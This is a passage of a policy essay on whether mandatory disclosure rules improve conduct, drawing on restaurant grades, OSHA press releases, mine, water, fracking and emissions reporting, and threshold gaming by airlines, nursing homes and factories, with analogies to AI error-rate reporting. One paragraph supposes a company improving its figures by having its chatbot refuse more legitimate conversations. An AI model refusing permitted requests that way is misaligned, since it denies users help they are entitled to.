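The second bracket is there to remove anything that affects hospital admissions in general. But the regression lacked a term that would let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends outside Los Angeles, so it used the average of the two trends for both.

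The fault matters most when the comparison group is the rest of Southern California. In logarithms, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the other counties, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The formula gives (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or 0.01, which is almost no change. Replacing both trends outside Los Angeles with their average, −0.05, gives (−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05), or −0.27, which would be a fall of about 24 percent.

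The missing term explains only part of the original result. With all of California as the comparison group, adding it cuts the estimated effect of compulsory cards from about 27 percent to 18 percent, which is still statistically significant. Ho and colleagues found that the effect lost significance only when they also accounted for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its Southern California neighbors or by adding campylobacter, another common foodborne infection, so that salmonella counted for less in the total.

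The grades may still have prevented some illness, but hospital admissions are too erratic to show whether they did. With Southern California as the comparison group, the margin of error for the estimated effect of compulsory cards from 1993 to 2009 runs from a fall in admissions of about 14 percent to a rise of about 23 percent.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and on customer demand, and said they had no evidence against either.

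### The reply and the answer to it

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accepted that results that included the missing term were more trustworthy, and that the fall was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. But they suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene outside the county, for instance if a restaurant chain retrained its staff in Orange County along with those in Los Angeles. Comparing Los Angeles with its neighbors would then hide a real benefit.

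In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that such a benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the estimated fall appeared in the first quarter of 1998 and was equally large across a region of more than 55,000 square miles. The timing is even harder to explain because, in Jin and Leslie's own data, Los Angeles restaurants had no card to display about 85 percent of the time that quarter, as inspectors had not yet visited them.

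Handan-Nader and Ho also added data from 1993 and 1994. Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups followed parallel trends before the policy began, and the added years showed that Los Angeles and Northern California had not. If the grades did affect neighboring counties, the original study would also be flawed because it counted those counties as unaffected.

The egg explanation is much more convincing, so the 20 percent figure should no longer count as evidence that grades prevent illness. The revenue finding looks more reliable because it rests partly on comparing restaurants that had received a card with restaurants still waiting for an inspection, and inspectors arrived at random times.

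The rise in scores is harder to interpret. According to Ho and colleagues' online appendix, the ordinance that created the cards also required restaurant managers to become certified food handlers, and the county was changing its enforcement in other ways after the television report. Those changes may have made kitchens cleaner, or inspectors may have scored more generously.

### Scores that stop just above the line

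There is good evidence that inspectors did become more generous. Before the cards, inspection scores in Los Angeles formed a smooth curve. *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards* (Jin and Leslie, 2005) describes a spike afterward at 90, the lowest A, and a dip at 89. Company reports in other industries also tend to bunch on the favorable side of a threshold. The spike more likely came from inspectors overlooking a violation when they reached 89 than from owners aiming for 90, since few owners could control an inspection that precisely. Inspectors told Jin and Leslie that managers put much more pressure on them than before, for example by complaining of discrimination.

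Jin and Leslie called this a mild form of grade inflation, as long as inspectors weren't also raising scores that deserved to be lower. The spike can't show whether they were, because an inspector who raises an 84 to a 93 leaves no visible trace.

Kovacs and colleagues (2018) linked grade inflation to repeated contact between an inspector and a restaurant. An inspector who expects to return in six months has a reason to stay on good terms with the manager. New York City assigns inspectors at random, which should reduce this inflation.

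### New York City

New York introduced letter grades in July 2010. Inspectors there add points for violations instead of deducting them, so a lower score is better. A score of 13 or less earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. A restaurant that misses an A gets a second inspection within about a month, before its grade becomes final. It can also contest the result at a tribunal, and may hang a "Grade Pending" sign in the meantime.

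Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2015), in *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, found that final scores improved by about 4 points, or 17 percent of the earlier average, and then kept improving slowly. But scores on first inspections initially got slightly worse. Final scores include second visits, which owners know are coming, so some of the improvement may come only from restaurants cleaning up for a retest. A more encouraging study that they cite, by Wong and colleagues, found that restaurants became much more likely to score an A on the unannounced first visit.

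Meltzer and colleagues report that after grading began, restaurants scoring in the B or C range became much more likely to have their scores improved on appeal to the tribunal. The posted grade therefore partly reflects how willing the owner was to contest the score.

Restaurant revenue rose after grading began, but so did revenue at other businesses in the city. Meltzer and colleagues found no significant difference in revenue between restaurants that entered the system early in its first year and those that entered later. In a related study, Schwartz and colleagues found that a better grade increased a restaurant's sales. These results can both be right if diners moved from B restaurants to A restaurants without eating out more often.

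Whether those diners chose cleaner kitchens depends on how reliable the grades are. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho found that a New York restaurant's earlier scores explained less than 2 percent of the variation in its later results. He blamed complicated, imprecise rules that inspectors applied inconsistently. If he was right, an A this year barely helps predict next year's result. Scores in Los Angeles were more reliable. Before the cards, two restaurants chosen at random differed by 13.5 points on average, while two inspections of the same restaurant differed by 8.8. A single grade therefore gave some indication, though a noisy one, of which kitchens were usually cleaner.

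Ho also concluded that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. This could happen because, under the rules, every missed A leads to another inspection and often to a hearing. Inspectors who return to decide between an A and a B have less time for dangerous kitchens.

Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found that *Salmonella* infections fell in New York City relative to the rest of the state after restaurant grading began. Restaurant inspectors don't record infections, so their leniency can't explain the fall. But the study compares one city with one surrounding region, and researchers who made that kind of comparison in Los Angeles mistook the effect of a change in the egg supply for an effect of grades. The New York result is some evidence that grades reduce illness, but not enough to show that they do.

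### The randomized trial in Seattle

Ho's group eventually ran its trial in King County, which includes Seattle. The county had decided to grade every restaurant in 2017, so the researchers could not leave any ungraded. Instead, they divided the county into four regions with similar histories of foodborne illness and randomized the order in which grading would begin in them (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020, *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*). Although an outbreak could still strike one region, it could not have influenced which region went first.

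The county tried to avoid the known weaknesses of grades. It based each grade on the last four inspections instead of a single inspection, counted only the most serious violations, and adjusted for differences in strictness between inspection areas. It had also sent inspectors in random pairs to score the same kitchens separately, and a randomized test in 2016 showed that this made them more accurate and consistent.

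The grades had no appreciable effect on illness or hospital admissions. A separate team, trained by the federal Food and Drug Administration, watched restaurants for 18 months without grading them and saw no appreciable change in how they handled food. The county's regular inspectors, however, may have become less likely to cite serious violations for the same kitchen practices, which a researcher with only the official scores could have mistaken for better hygiene. The public may also have reported more suspected food poisoning, which could help officials find outbreaks.

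The trial had about an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in illness, so it could easily have missed a fall of 5 percent. All four regions had grades by the end of the rollout, which left little time to compare graded regions with ungraded ones. The trial is still the best available evidence on grades and illness, and it does not support the large effect reported in Los Angeles.

### How the result spread

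The result had circulated for nearly 15 years before anyone re-examined the hospital data. Ho and colleagues identified 44 jurisdictions in seven countries that had considered publishing restaurant inspection results since 2003. In 27 of them, officials or commentators cited the Los Angeles finding on illness, nearly always as settled fact. One exception was the health officer of Hamilton, Ontario, who doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of the grades. In 2007 a governor of the Federal Reserve cited Jin and Leslie's study as evidence that disclosure changes how both consumers and suppliers behave. New York set aside $3.2 million to introduce its grades, increasing its food safety budget by about 19 percent.

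Supporters also used the study to argue for compulsory display, although Jin and Leslie had found no significant difference between the effects of compulsory and voluntary cards on illness. Maricopa County, Arizona, provides better grounds for compulsion. It let restaurants choose whether to take part, and only 58 percent of inspections led to a grade online, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016).

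CityHealth still repeats the claim about illness. Its web page *A, B, or C?*, which urges cities to adopt grading, credits the Los Angeles program with a 13.1 percent decrease in hospitalizations. Jin and Leslie reported a fall of about that size in a 2005 study written with county health officials. When Ho and colleagues repeated the study's simplest comparison, they found a fall of about 4 percent, which was not statistically significant. They got a fall of about 14 percent only when they left out places and periods with very few cases, as the original study may have done.

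An electricity supplier's published error rate could mislead a legislature in the same way. If the rate fell from 3 percent to 2 percent after reporting became compulsory, an audit might confirm the supplier's count, but customers could still be losing power as often as before. The legislature would need a second measure that the supplier's reviewers don't produce, such as the number of wrongful disconnections, going back several years before the law. It could also copy King County and randomly assign groups of companies different dates to start reporting. King County's core trial cost the government little and did not delay the program, but the researchers had to design it before grading began.

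## Pressure from the press, investors, neighbors and managers

Several disclosure rules seem to have improved conduct even where customers were unlikely or unable to act on the information, because it reached local reporters, workers, investors, residents or other managers. A diner can see a hygiene grade before sitting down, but hardly anyone looks up a factory's safety violations before buying its products, and a household can't switch to the next town's tap water.

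### Shaming one employer to warn the others

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in just over half of American states. Together with its state counterparts, it inspects fewer than one workplace in a hundred each year. In 2009 OSHA began routinely sending press releases about its largest fines to local newspapers and trade magazines. Each release named the employer and described the violations. Regional offices were supposed to issue one whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

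*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff as if chance had separated them. OSHA didn't announce its cutoffs, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below them, and a company fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000. The paper examines what inspectors found over the next three years at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

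A press release about one workplace's violations led to 73 percent fewer violations at competitors within 5 kilometers and about 30 percent fewer within 50 kilometers. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent, so bad press about a nearby competitor seems to have worked better than an inspection.

Johnson concluded that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to reduce violations as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In three years, OSHA makes about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry as the one named in the release and within 50 kilometers of it. If the release cuts violations by 30 percent at each and an inspection would cut them by 48 percent, the release has the same effect as 311 × 0.30 / 0.48, or about 194 inspections, which is close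 to 210 given the rounding. In a 2017 draft, Johnson counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers and got 40, so the estimate depends heavily on how far the effect reaches.

The estimates are also imprecise, because OSHA often didn't follow its own cutoff for issuing press releases. In the sample within 5 kilometers, a fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Workplaces near an employer fined just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations. Dividing that by 0.24 gives a fall of about 1.7 violations per press release, from an average of 2.3. The margin of error in Johnson's appendix extends from a fall of roughly a fifth of violations to a fall of all of them.

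Inspectors could have become more lenient, as they may have done with restaurants. Johnson's draft therefore also counted inspections that followed a death or an accident that hospitalized at least three workers, because inspectors can't easily overlook such events. There were 47 percent fewer of these inspections near employers fined just above the cutoff, though such events are rare and the result was barely statistically significant.

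Workers seem to have supplied much of the pressure. Violations fell where unions were strong but did not measurably change where they were weak. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that after a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby workplaces in the same industry, which led to more inspections and fewer injuries. Customers sometimes reacted too. Starbucks dropped a flavoring supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy.

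Another possibility is that managers learned from the releases what inspectors were looking for. Johnson doubts this, because violations of rules the releases didn't mention fell by the same number as violations of rules they did mention. But the unmentioned violations were initially more common, so they fell by only 15 percent, compared with 25 percent for the mentioned ones. Some managers may well have used the releases to prepare for their next inspection.

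Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the 2009 press release policy, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit press releases with improving it. He also pointed out that an employer with a hundred lesser violations and a small fine would get no publicity. A critic writing for the Cato Institute objected that the releases embellished the allegations and disparaged employers in harsher words than the citations used. The first Trump administration ended the policy.

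### Putting mine-safety records in front of investors

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mine owners that file financial reports with the SEC include their safety citations and injuries in those reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already published the same records on its website, so the law only put them where investors would see them.

Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports under the Dodd-Frank Act with mines whose owners did not. The rule reduced safety citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

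A company also had to notify the SEC separately after a particularly serious breach, and investors reacted more strongly when it did. The typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the breach appeared only on the safety agency's website, and mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much.

Anything else that affected owners with SEC filings at the same time could distort the comparison. Three months before the law passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A listed company owned the mine, which may have made other listed owners more careful. Mine operators also report their own injuries, so some of the 13 percent drop in injuries could be underreporting. This is less of a concern for citations because inspectors issue them.

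Labor productivity also fell by 0.9 percent at the mines covered by the rule. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* estimated that after a disaster, accident rates fell sharply at mines in the same state, but productivity was down 11 percent in the second year, and the lost output was worth 2.51 times as much as the safety gains. Disclosure caused a much smaller loss, but nobody can judge from the injury figures alone whether the rule was worthwhile.

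Woody objects in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the law imposed these costs on only some mine owners. Miners at private companies are just as likely to need protection, but no public shareholders can embarrass their employers.

### Water reports and the people who write them

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to prepare an annual report for their customers on contaminants and violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers and found that mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent. Large suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years, so the reduction amounts to roughly one fewer violation per large supplier every five to seven years.

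Households could not switch to another supplier of piped water, so Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, suspected that suppliers feared a political reaction from residents. They thought it unlikely that managers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

A national follow-up led them to nearly the opposite view. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used records from 46,900 suppliers. Having to publish a report, even in a local newspaper, cut health-related violations by about 33 percent, and the effect lasted for at least the first four years. But mailing the report made no consistent difference. The improvement also didn't depend on residents' income, race or voting, as it might have if suppliers were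 afraid of residents. Baker and colleagues now think the most likely explanation is that managers learned from the reporting and improved their procedures.

They reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others, since they had no data on the suppliers' procedures. The national result also has a weakness, because its comparison group was suppliers with 500 customers or fewer, which differ from a city's water department in many ways. When Baker and colleagues left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and made their fullest adjustment for size, the effect disappeared.

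Suppliers might also have reduced the violations people notice while increasing others. Disinfecting water more heavily kills germs but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Violations of the by-product limits did not rise, although they were so rare that the test was weak. Earlier research had found that some suppliers avoided violations by taking extra water samples, which kept the share that tested positive for bacteria under the limit. The national data can't show whether the reports encouraged more of this.

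### Fracking wells and local protest

The workplace, mine and water rules all publicized violations. Around 2010, American states began imposing milder disclosure rules on companies that use hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, to extract oil and gas. For each new well, the operator had to disclose its own name, the well's exact location and the chemicals it pumped underground, but not whether it had polluted anything.

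Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested the effect on rivers and streams in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. They measured salts that fracking wastewater contains in high concentrations, and used difference-in-differences to compare watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it. Because states adopted the rules at different times, a single national event could not easily explain the result.

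Salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent after disclosure became compulsory, though the fall was not generally significant for one of the four salts. The timing also suggests that the decline came from the wells. Salt levels normally spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces large amounts of wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22 percent. Spills also became less common. Salt concentrations did not fall significantly in watersheds with only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover.

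Bonetti and colleagues also examined who applied the pressure. Protests, local news coverage of fracking's effects and the number of volunteers at anti-fracking groups all increased soon after the rules took effect. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and in counties where listed companies owned more of the wells. These counties may also differ in other ways, so the evidence on who applied the pressure is weaker than the evidence that the water became cleaner.

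Public anger might have produced both the disclosure rules and better behavior. Bonetti and colleagues tested whether protest, politics or the economy explained when states adopted the rules, and concluded that none of them did. They also adjusted for other fracking rules. The drillers did not supply the water measurements, which is a major advantage over most research on disclosure. Alongside the improvement, companies started only slightly fewer new wells, and output from the wells they did drill was unchanged.

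### Emissions moved to plants that didn't report

Power companies improved their published figures more than their conduct. A federal program that began in 2010 makes large industrial sites disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants in the program cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent. But companies that also owned exempt plants moved some of their emissions there. At some small exempt plants, emissions rose by at least 25 percent, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues looked at whole companies and found that those in the program became less carbon-intensive but did not reduce their total emissions.

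If an electricity supplier had to publish error rates for its chatbot but not for its automated phone line, it could send difficult billing disputes to the phone line. The chatbot's error rate would fall, but customers might get worse answers than before.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that sites in the same program reduced emissions by 7.9 percent after their data became public, apparently because managers could compare their sites with those of their peers. Worry about future laws seems to have motivated them. Measuring emissions without disclosing the results did not seem to reduce emissions. This counts against Orts's suggestion that producing a figure can be enough, and it is consistent with the evidence that Pennsylvania surgeons responded to learning how they compared with colleagues. If AI companies are similar, a manager who already knows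 that 3 percent of the chatbot's answers are wrong may do little until a rival reports 1 percent.

### Whether AI figures would meet the same conditions

The four cases that track violations or pollution directly have several things in common.

| | What counted as bad | Who recorded it | Who probably reacted | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | Breaking a safety rule | Government inspectors | Workers and nearby employers | Install a guardrail |
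| Mines | Breaking a safety rule, or an injury | Inspectors for violations, owners for injuries | Investors | Fix the hazard |
| Drinking water | Exceeding a legal limit or skipping a required treatment | Suppliers, reporting to the state | Suppliers' own managers | Improve treatment |
| Fracking | No violation needed | Operators for wells, monitoring stations for water | Local press and campaigners | Handle wastewater better |

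AI figures would often lack a legal definition of bad conduct. Readers know it is bad when a factory breaks the law nine times, but they can't judge a 3 percent error rate without a comparison. The People-First bills leave even the choice of metrics to a regulator. The fracking rules worked without a legal definition of bad conduct, but residents were already worried about the wells and mostly needed to know who was drilling where. The nearest AI equivalent would be a public list of the hospitals, landlords and welfare offices that use AI to make decisions about people.

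The deployer would also record its own errors. Power plants and water suppliers report on themselves too, and self-reporting has caused problems before, for example in the US register of toxic releases. A false record can be a crime, as in Cruise's case, but a prosecutor first needs evidence that it is false. Wrongful disconnections by the electricity supplier could provide outside evidence, as salt in rivers did for fracking, because customers without power will complain, but there would be no similar evidence of a companion app making a lonely user lonelier.

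Some AI systems have an obvious audience for their statistics. If a city uses software to decide who gets housing aid, the local paper and tenants' groups have good reason to read its error rate. A general-purpose chatbot's users are too spread out to form a local audience, so scrutiny depends on national reporters, who will watch the few largest companies and ignore thousands of small deployers. Investors may watch the publicly traded companies. Employees could also apply pressure, but the OSHA results suggest that they need some bargaining power to do so. Sought-after engineers at AI companies have it, but call-center workers whom a chatbot may soon replace probably don't.

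Whether a fix is available varies just as much. The supplier can connect its chatbot to the current price list, which is about as straightforward as installing a guardrail. A company whose chatbot encourages emotional dependence has no equally dependable fix, and the quickest way to improve its figures may be to have the chatbot refuse more conversations. Some of those refusals would protect people, but others would be a downside of disclosure, like the lost output at the mines, and would be visible only if the company also had to report how many legitimate requests it refused.

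## Thresholds, definitions and false reports

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by turning away dangerous cases. Even a company that serves everyone can make its figures look better than its service. It might neglect whatever the figures leave out, move events to the favorable side of a cut-off, redefine what counts as an event, send complaints somewhere nobody counts them, or lie. Only lying is always dishonest, and managers may do some of the other things without thinking of them as gaming.

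### Effort follows the published figure

The standard explanation of neglect comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well.

A simplified version fits the electricity supplier. Suppose it must publish its chatbot's error rate on tariff questions but not on payment plans. Its staff put effort *a* into tariff answers and effort *b* into payment-plan advice. Each unit of effort on either task already brings the supplier a gain of *v*, because good answers mean fewer angry calls. Publication adds a further gain of *p* for each unit of effort on tariffs. The total cost of the effort is:

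cost = ½a² + ½b² + kab

The number *k* measures how much the two tasks compete for the same people's time. When it is above zero, more work on one task makes extra work on the other more expensive. The supplier increases each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

a + kb = v + p

b + ka = v

Solving them gives:

a = v/(1 + k) + p/(1 − k²)

b = v/(1 + k) − kp/(1 − k²)

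The reward from publication raises *a* and lowers *b*. If *v* is 3 and *k* is 0.5, the supplier puts 2 units of effort into each task before publication. If publication adds a gain of 1.5, effort on tariffs doubles to 4 and effort on payment plans halves to 1. Total effort grows from 4 units to 5. But a mistake on a payment plan can leave someone without power. If customers therefore benefit three times as much from a unit of effort on payment plans as from a unit on tariffs, the total benefit falls from 8 to 7.

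The harm depends on *k*. If the tasks don't compete, publication doesn't make payment plans worse. If work on one helps the other, as it might when engineers connect the chatbot to customers' account records, *k* is negative and publication improves both. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, a weak reward for the measurable one can be better than a strong reward.

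### Nursing homes and the care nobody published

In 2002 the US government's Nursing Home Quality Initiative began publishing selected measures of the care in each nursing home. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes' scores then improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have shifted effort toward the published measures rather than saved money. Demand for places also began to respond to changes in the published scores, which gave homes a reason to make this shift.

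*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a separate paper by Lu, found that nonprofit nursing homes responded as strongly as commercial ones and in the same pattern, which suggests that the profit motive does not explain the response.

Rachel Werner and colleagues reported a more favorable result in 2009. Unpublished aspects of nursing-home care had improved on average after the program began, and had improved most at homes that scored well or made large gains on the published measures. At low-scoring homes, unpublished care stayed the same or got worse. The model allows for both outcomes. A well-run home may fix a published problem by training its nurses better, which also improves unpublished care, while a struggling home can only reassign the nurses it has, which takes them away from other care.

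Researchers could detect the neglect only because they had data on more aspects of care than the government published. A regulator of AI systems could likewise collect twenty measures but publish only five, changing the five from time to time. The supplier would then have less reason to neglect payment plans, since next year's table might include them. But readers could no longer track a measure once it left the table.

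### Fourteen minutes late is on time

Cut-offs can distort effort even within a single measure. Since 1987 the US Department of Transportation has required large airlines to submit flight records, and it ranks the airlines every month by the share of their flights that arrive on time. A flight is on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes after its scheduled arrival. The American Economic Association notes that the rankings get wide news coverage, but the reports rarely give much context about how the data are collected.

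Suppose one flight is going to be 16 minutes late and another an hour late. If the ground crew saves 2 minutes on the first, the airline's score improves, but saving 40 minutes on the second leaves the score unchanged, even though the passengers on that flight gain far more.

Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2015), in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, used millions of flight records to test whether airlines rush only the planes that are about to miss the on-time cut-off. A plane's final delay is fairly predictable by the time it lands, so if an airline does this, those planes should taxi to the gate faster than planes heading for a delay of 5 or 30 minutes. Airlines differed in how they responded to the cut-off, and the differences were related to how each company was run.

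Pay was a likely reason, since ground crews would otherwise have little cause to care about a government ranking. From 1995, Continental Airlines paid each employee $65 for every month it finished in the top five. A company that ties managers' bonuses to its chatbot's published error rate should expect similar attempts to game the figure.

Getting a plane to the gate 2 minutes sooner helps its passengers, but employees who recorded arrival times by hand could also just report a 16-minute delay as 14 minutes. Forbes and colleagues identified which aircraft reported their arrivals automatically, because those times are much harder to falsify.

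The distortion was detectable because the department collects the delay in minutes, and using those minutes in the rankings could also help reduce it. If the rankings used average delay, or several cut-offs instead of one, an airline would get some credit for saving 40 minutes on its most delayed flight.

A company can tune software to a cut-off more precisely than a ground crew can work to one. California's new robotaxi reports include braking harder than 5 meters per second squared, so a company could program its cars to brake at 4.9 whenever possible. Those events would no longer appear in the reports, though passengers would feel almost the same jolt. If the reports showed how often cars braked at each level of force, a cluster at 4.9 would be obvious, much as a spike in scores at 90 revealed that restaurant inspectors were being lenient.

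### Changing the schedule or the diagnosis

An airline can also change what counts as late, because it writes the schedule. A flight that takes 2 hours and 20 minutes is 20 minutes late if the airline scheduled 2 hours, but if it scheduled 2 hours and 10 minutes, the flight is 10 minutes late and counts as on time. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, point out this weakness in the American rule and study three airlines that became subject to it.

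A longer schedule can help passengers, since someone with a connection to catch is better off with a realistic arrival time than an optimistic one. But a rising on-time score could mean either that planes are getting faster or that schedules are getting longer. Readers can only tell which by comparing actual travel times on the same route over the years. Customers limit the practice a little, because a longer scheduled flight looks worse to them than a rival's shorter one.

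Redefinition does more harm when it conceals how a company treats people. In 2012 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began publishing the share of each nursing home's long-term residents who received antipsychotic drugs. Homes sometimes use these drugs to quiet people with dementia, for whom they can be dangerous. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, who may need the drugs, so a home can improve its figure by giving a resident that diagnosis.

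In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department reported on residents whom nursing homes had recorded as having schizophrenia but whose Medicare records showed no such diagnosis. Their number had nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019. Schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, so it is hard to think of an innocent reason for so large an increase among the elderly, though poor paperwork may explain some of the mismatches. The use of anticonvulsants, another kind of drug that can sedate people, also rose during the period. In 2023 CMS began auditing these diagnoses and lowering the ratings of homes that could not support them.

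The change of diagnosis shrinks the set of events that count, as did Apple's switch to counting only "important" disengagements. The electricity supplier could do the same by labeling its chatbot's payment-plan advice "general information" and leaving it out of the error rate. The remedy is to publish the number of exclusions alongside the rate. If the supplier excluded 2 percent of answers one quarter and 15 percent the next, a reader would know to ask why.

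### Factories that drop out of the register

Many disclosure laws exempt small operations, which gives companies slightly above the limit a reason to get below it. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Reported releases fell by 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, and some researchers took this as evidence that disclosure reduces pollution.

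A factory must report a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Both limits apply to the amount the factory handles, not the amount it releases. Suppose a factory cleans metal parts with 10,500 pounds of a solvent a year and releases 2,000 pounds of it. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it can go on releasing nearly 2,000 pounds without reporting them, and anyone who adds up the register will count its releases as zero.

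Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much reporting thresholds matter in Massachusetts, where factories must also report how much of each chemical they use. The state's form includes an optional question about why a factory has stopped reporting a chemical. An early version of her study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), counts 3,758 such cases between 1990 and 1999. About a third of the factories answered the question. In 66 percent of those answers, the factory said it still used the chemical but in amounts below the reporting threshold. In only about a fifth, it said it had stopped using the chemical or switched to something else.

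Nobody knows how much these factories went on releasing, so Bennear tried three assumptions. The table shows the fall in on-site releases from 1990 to 1999 under each one.

| Assumed releases after a factory went below the limit | Fall in total releases |
|---|---|
| None, as in the published figures | 75.7% |
| Falling by a fifth each year, like those of factories that still reported | 68.2% |
| Unchanged from the last report | 43.1% |

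Her best-known result, that up to 40 percent of the apparent decline may come from factories that stopped reporting, depends on the last assumption. That assumption is harsh but not absurd, because in 287 cases a factory went below the limit and later started reporting the chemical again, with releases that averaged 796 pounds more than before the gap. With the middle assumption, only about a tenth of the decline disappears. When Bennear included waste that factories sent elsewhere, the middle assumption removed about a third of the decline from 1991 to 1999.

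Pollution at the factories' own sites fell a lot under any of these assumptions, but comparisons between factories are less reliable. When Bennear sorted factories into four groups by their releases, the missing reports could put a factory in the wrong group up to 45 percent of the time. A newspaper's list of the worst local polluters could therefore be badly wrong even if every factory on it obeyed the law.

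Her figures don't show how many factories went below the limit on purpose. Those closest to it were the most likely to cross, but that would be true whether they were aiming for it or crossed by accident. Either way, using less of a toxic chemical is usually good.

The simplest remedy is to lower the reporting threshold. In January 2001, EPA cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, according to the Mercatus Center. Hardly any factory that uses lead on an industrial scale could get below 100 pounds, but many small businesses now had to fill in forms.

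AI laws will probably need exemptions for small companies too. If a law exempted chatbots with fewer than 100,000 users, a company could stay exempt by releasing one companion app under four names, with 90,000 users each. Counting users across all of a company's products would prevent this. Massachusetts's question is also worth copying, because it cost almost nothing and provided much of the evidence.

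### Facebook's hidden complaint form

A company that runs its own complaints system can lower its complaint count by making it harder to complain. The best-documented example comes from Germany, whose Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. The law required large social networks to give users an easy way to report illegal posts, such as incitement to hatred, and to delete obviously illegal ones within 24 hours of a complaint. Every six months, each network also had to publish how many complaints it had received and how many had led to deletions.

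Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the first reports, which covered January to June 2018.

| Network | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 |
| YouTube | 214,827 |
| Facebook | 886 |

Facebook had the most users of the three. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that it had almost no illegal content.

The explanation was where Facebook had put the form. Twitter and YouTube users could complain under the law through the ordinary tool for flagging a post. On Facebook, the button beside a post let users complain only that it broke the company's own rules, and the company did not count those complaints in its report. To make a complaint that counted, users had to find a separate form through a link next to the site's legal notice. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) says the form asked them to name the section of the criminal code that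 the post violated, explain why, and sign electronically. Heldt adds that the form warned users that a false statement could be punishable, which may have put off people with genuine complaints.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million. The office's president, Friehe (2020), told parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* that the main charge was that Facebook's report showed only a small part of the complaints the company had received. He described the complaint form as relatively hidden and hard to use. Facebook appealed, and the fine was still not final in June 2020.

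In Facebook's defense, the law did not require networks to build the new form into their existing flagging tools, and a user who reports a post for breaking its rules hasn't necessarily accused anyone of a crime. But many of the posts reported this way were probably also illegal, since Facebook's rules overlapped heavily with German criminal law. The company checked every complaint against its own rules first, even when a user had filed it under the law.

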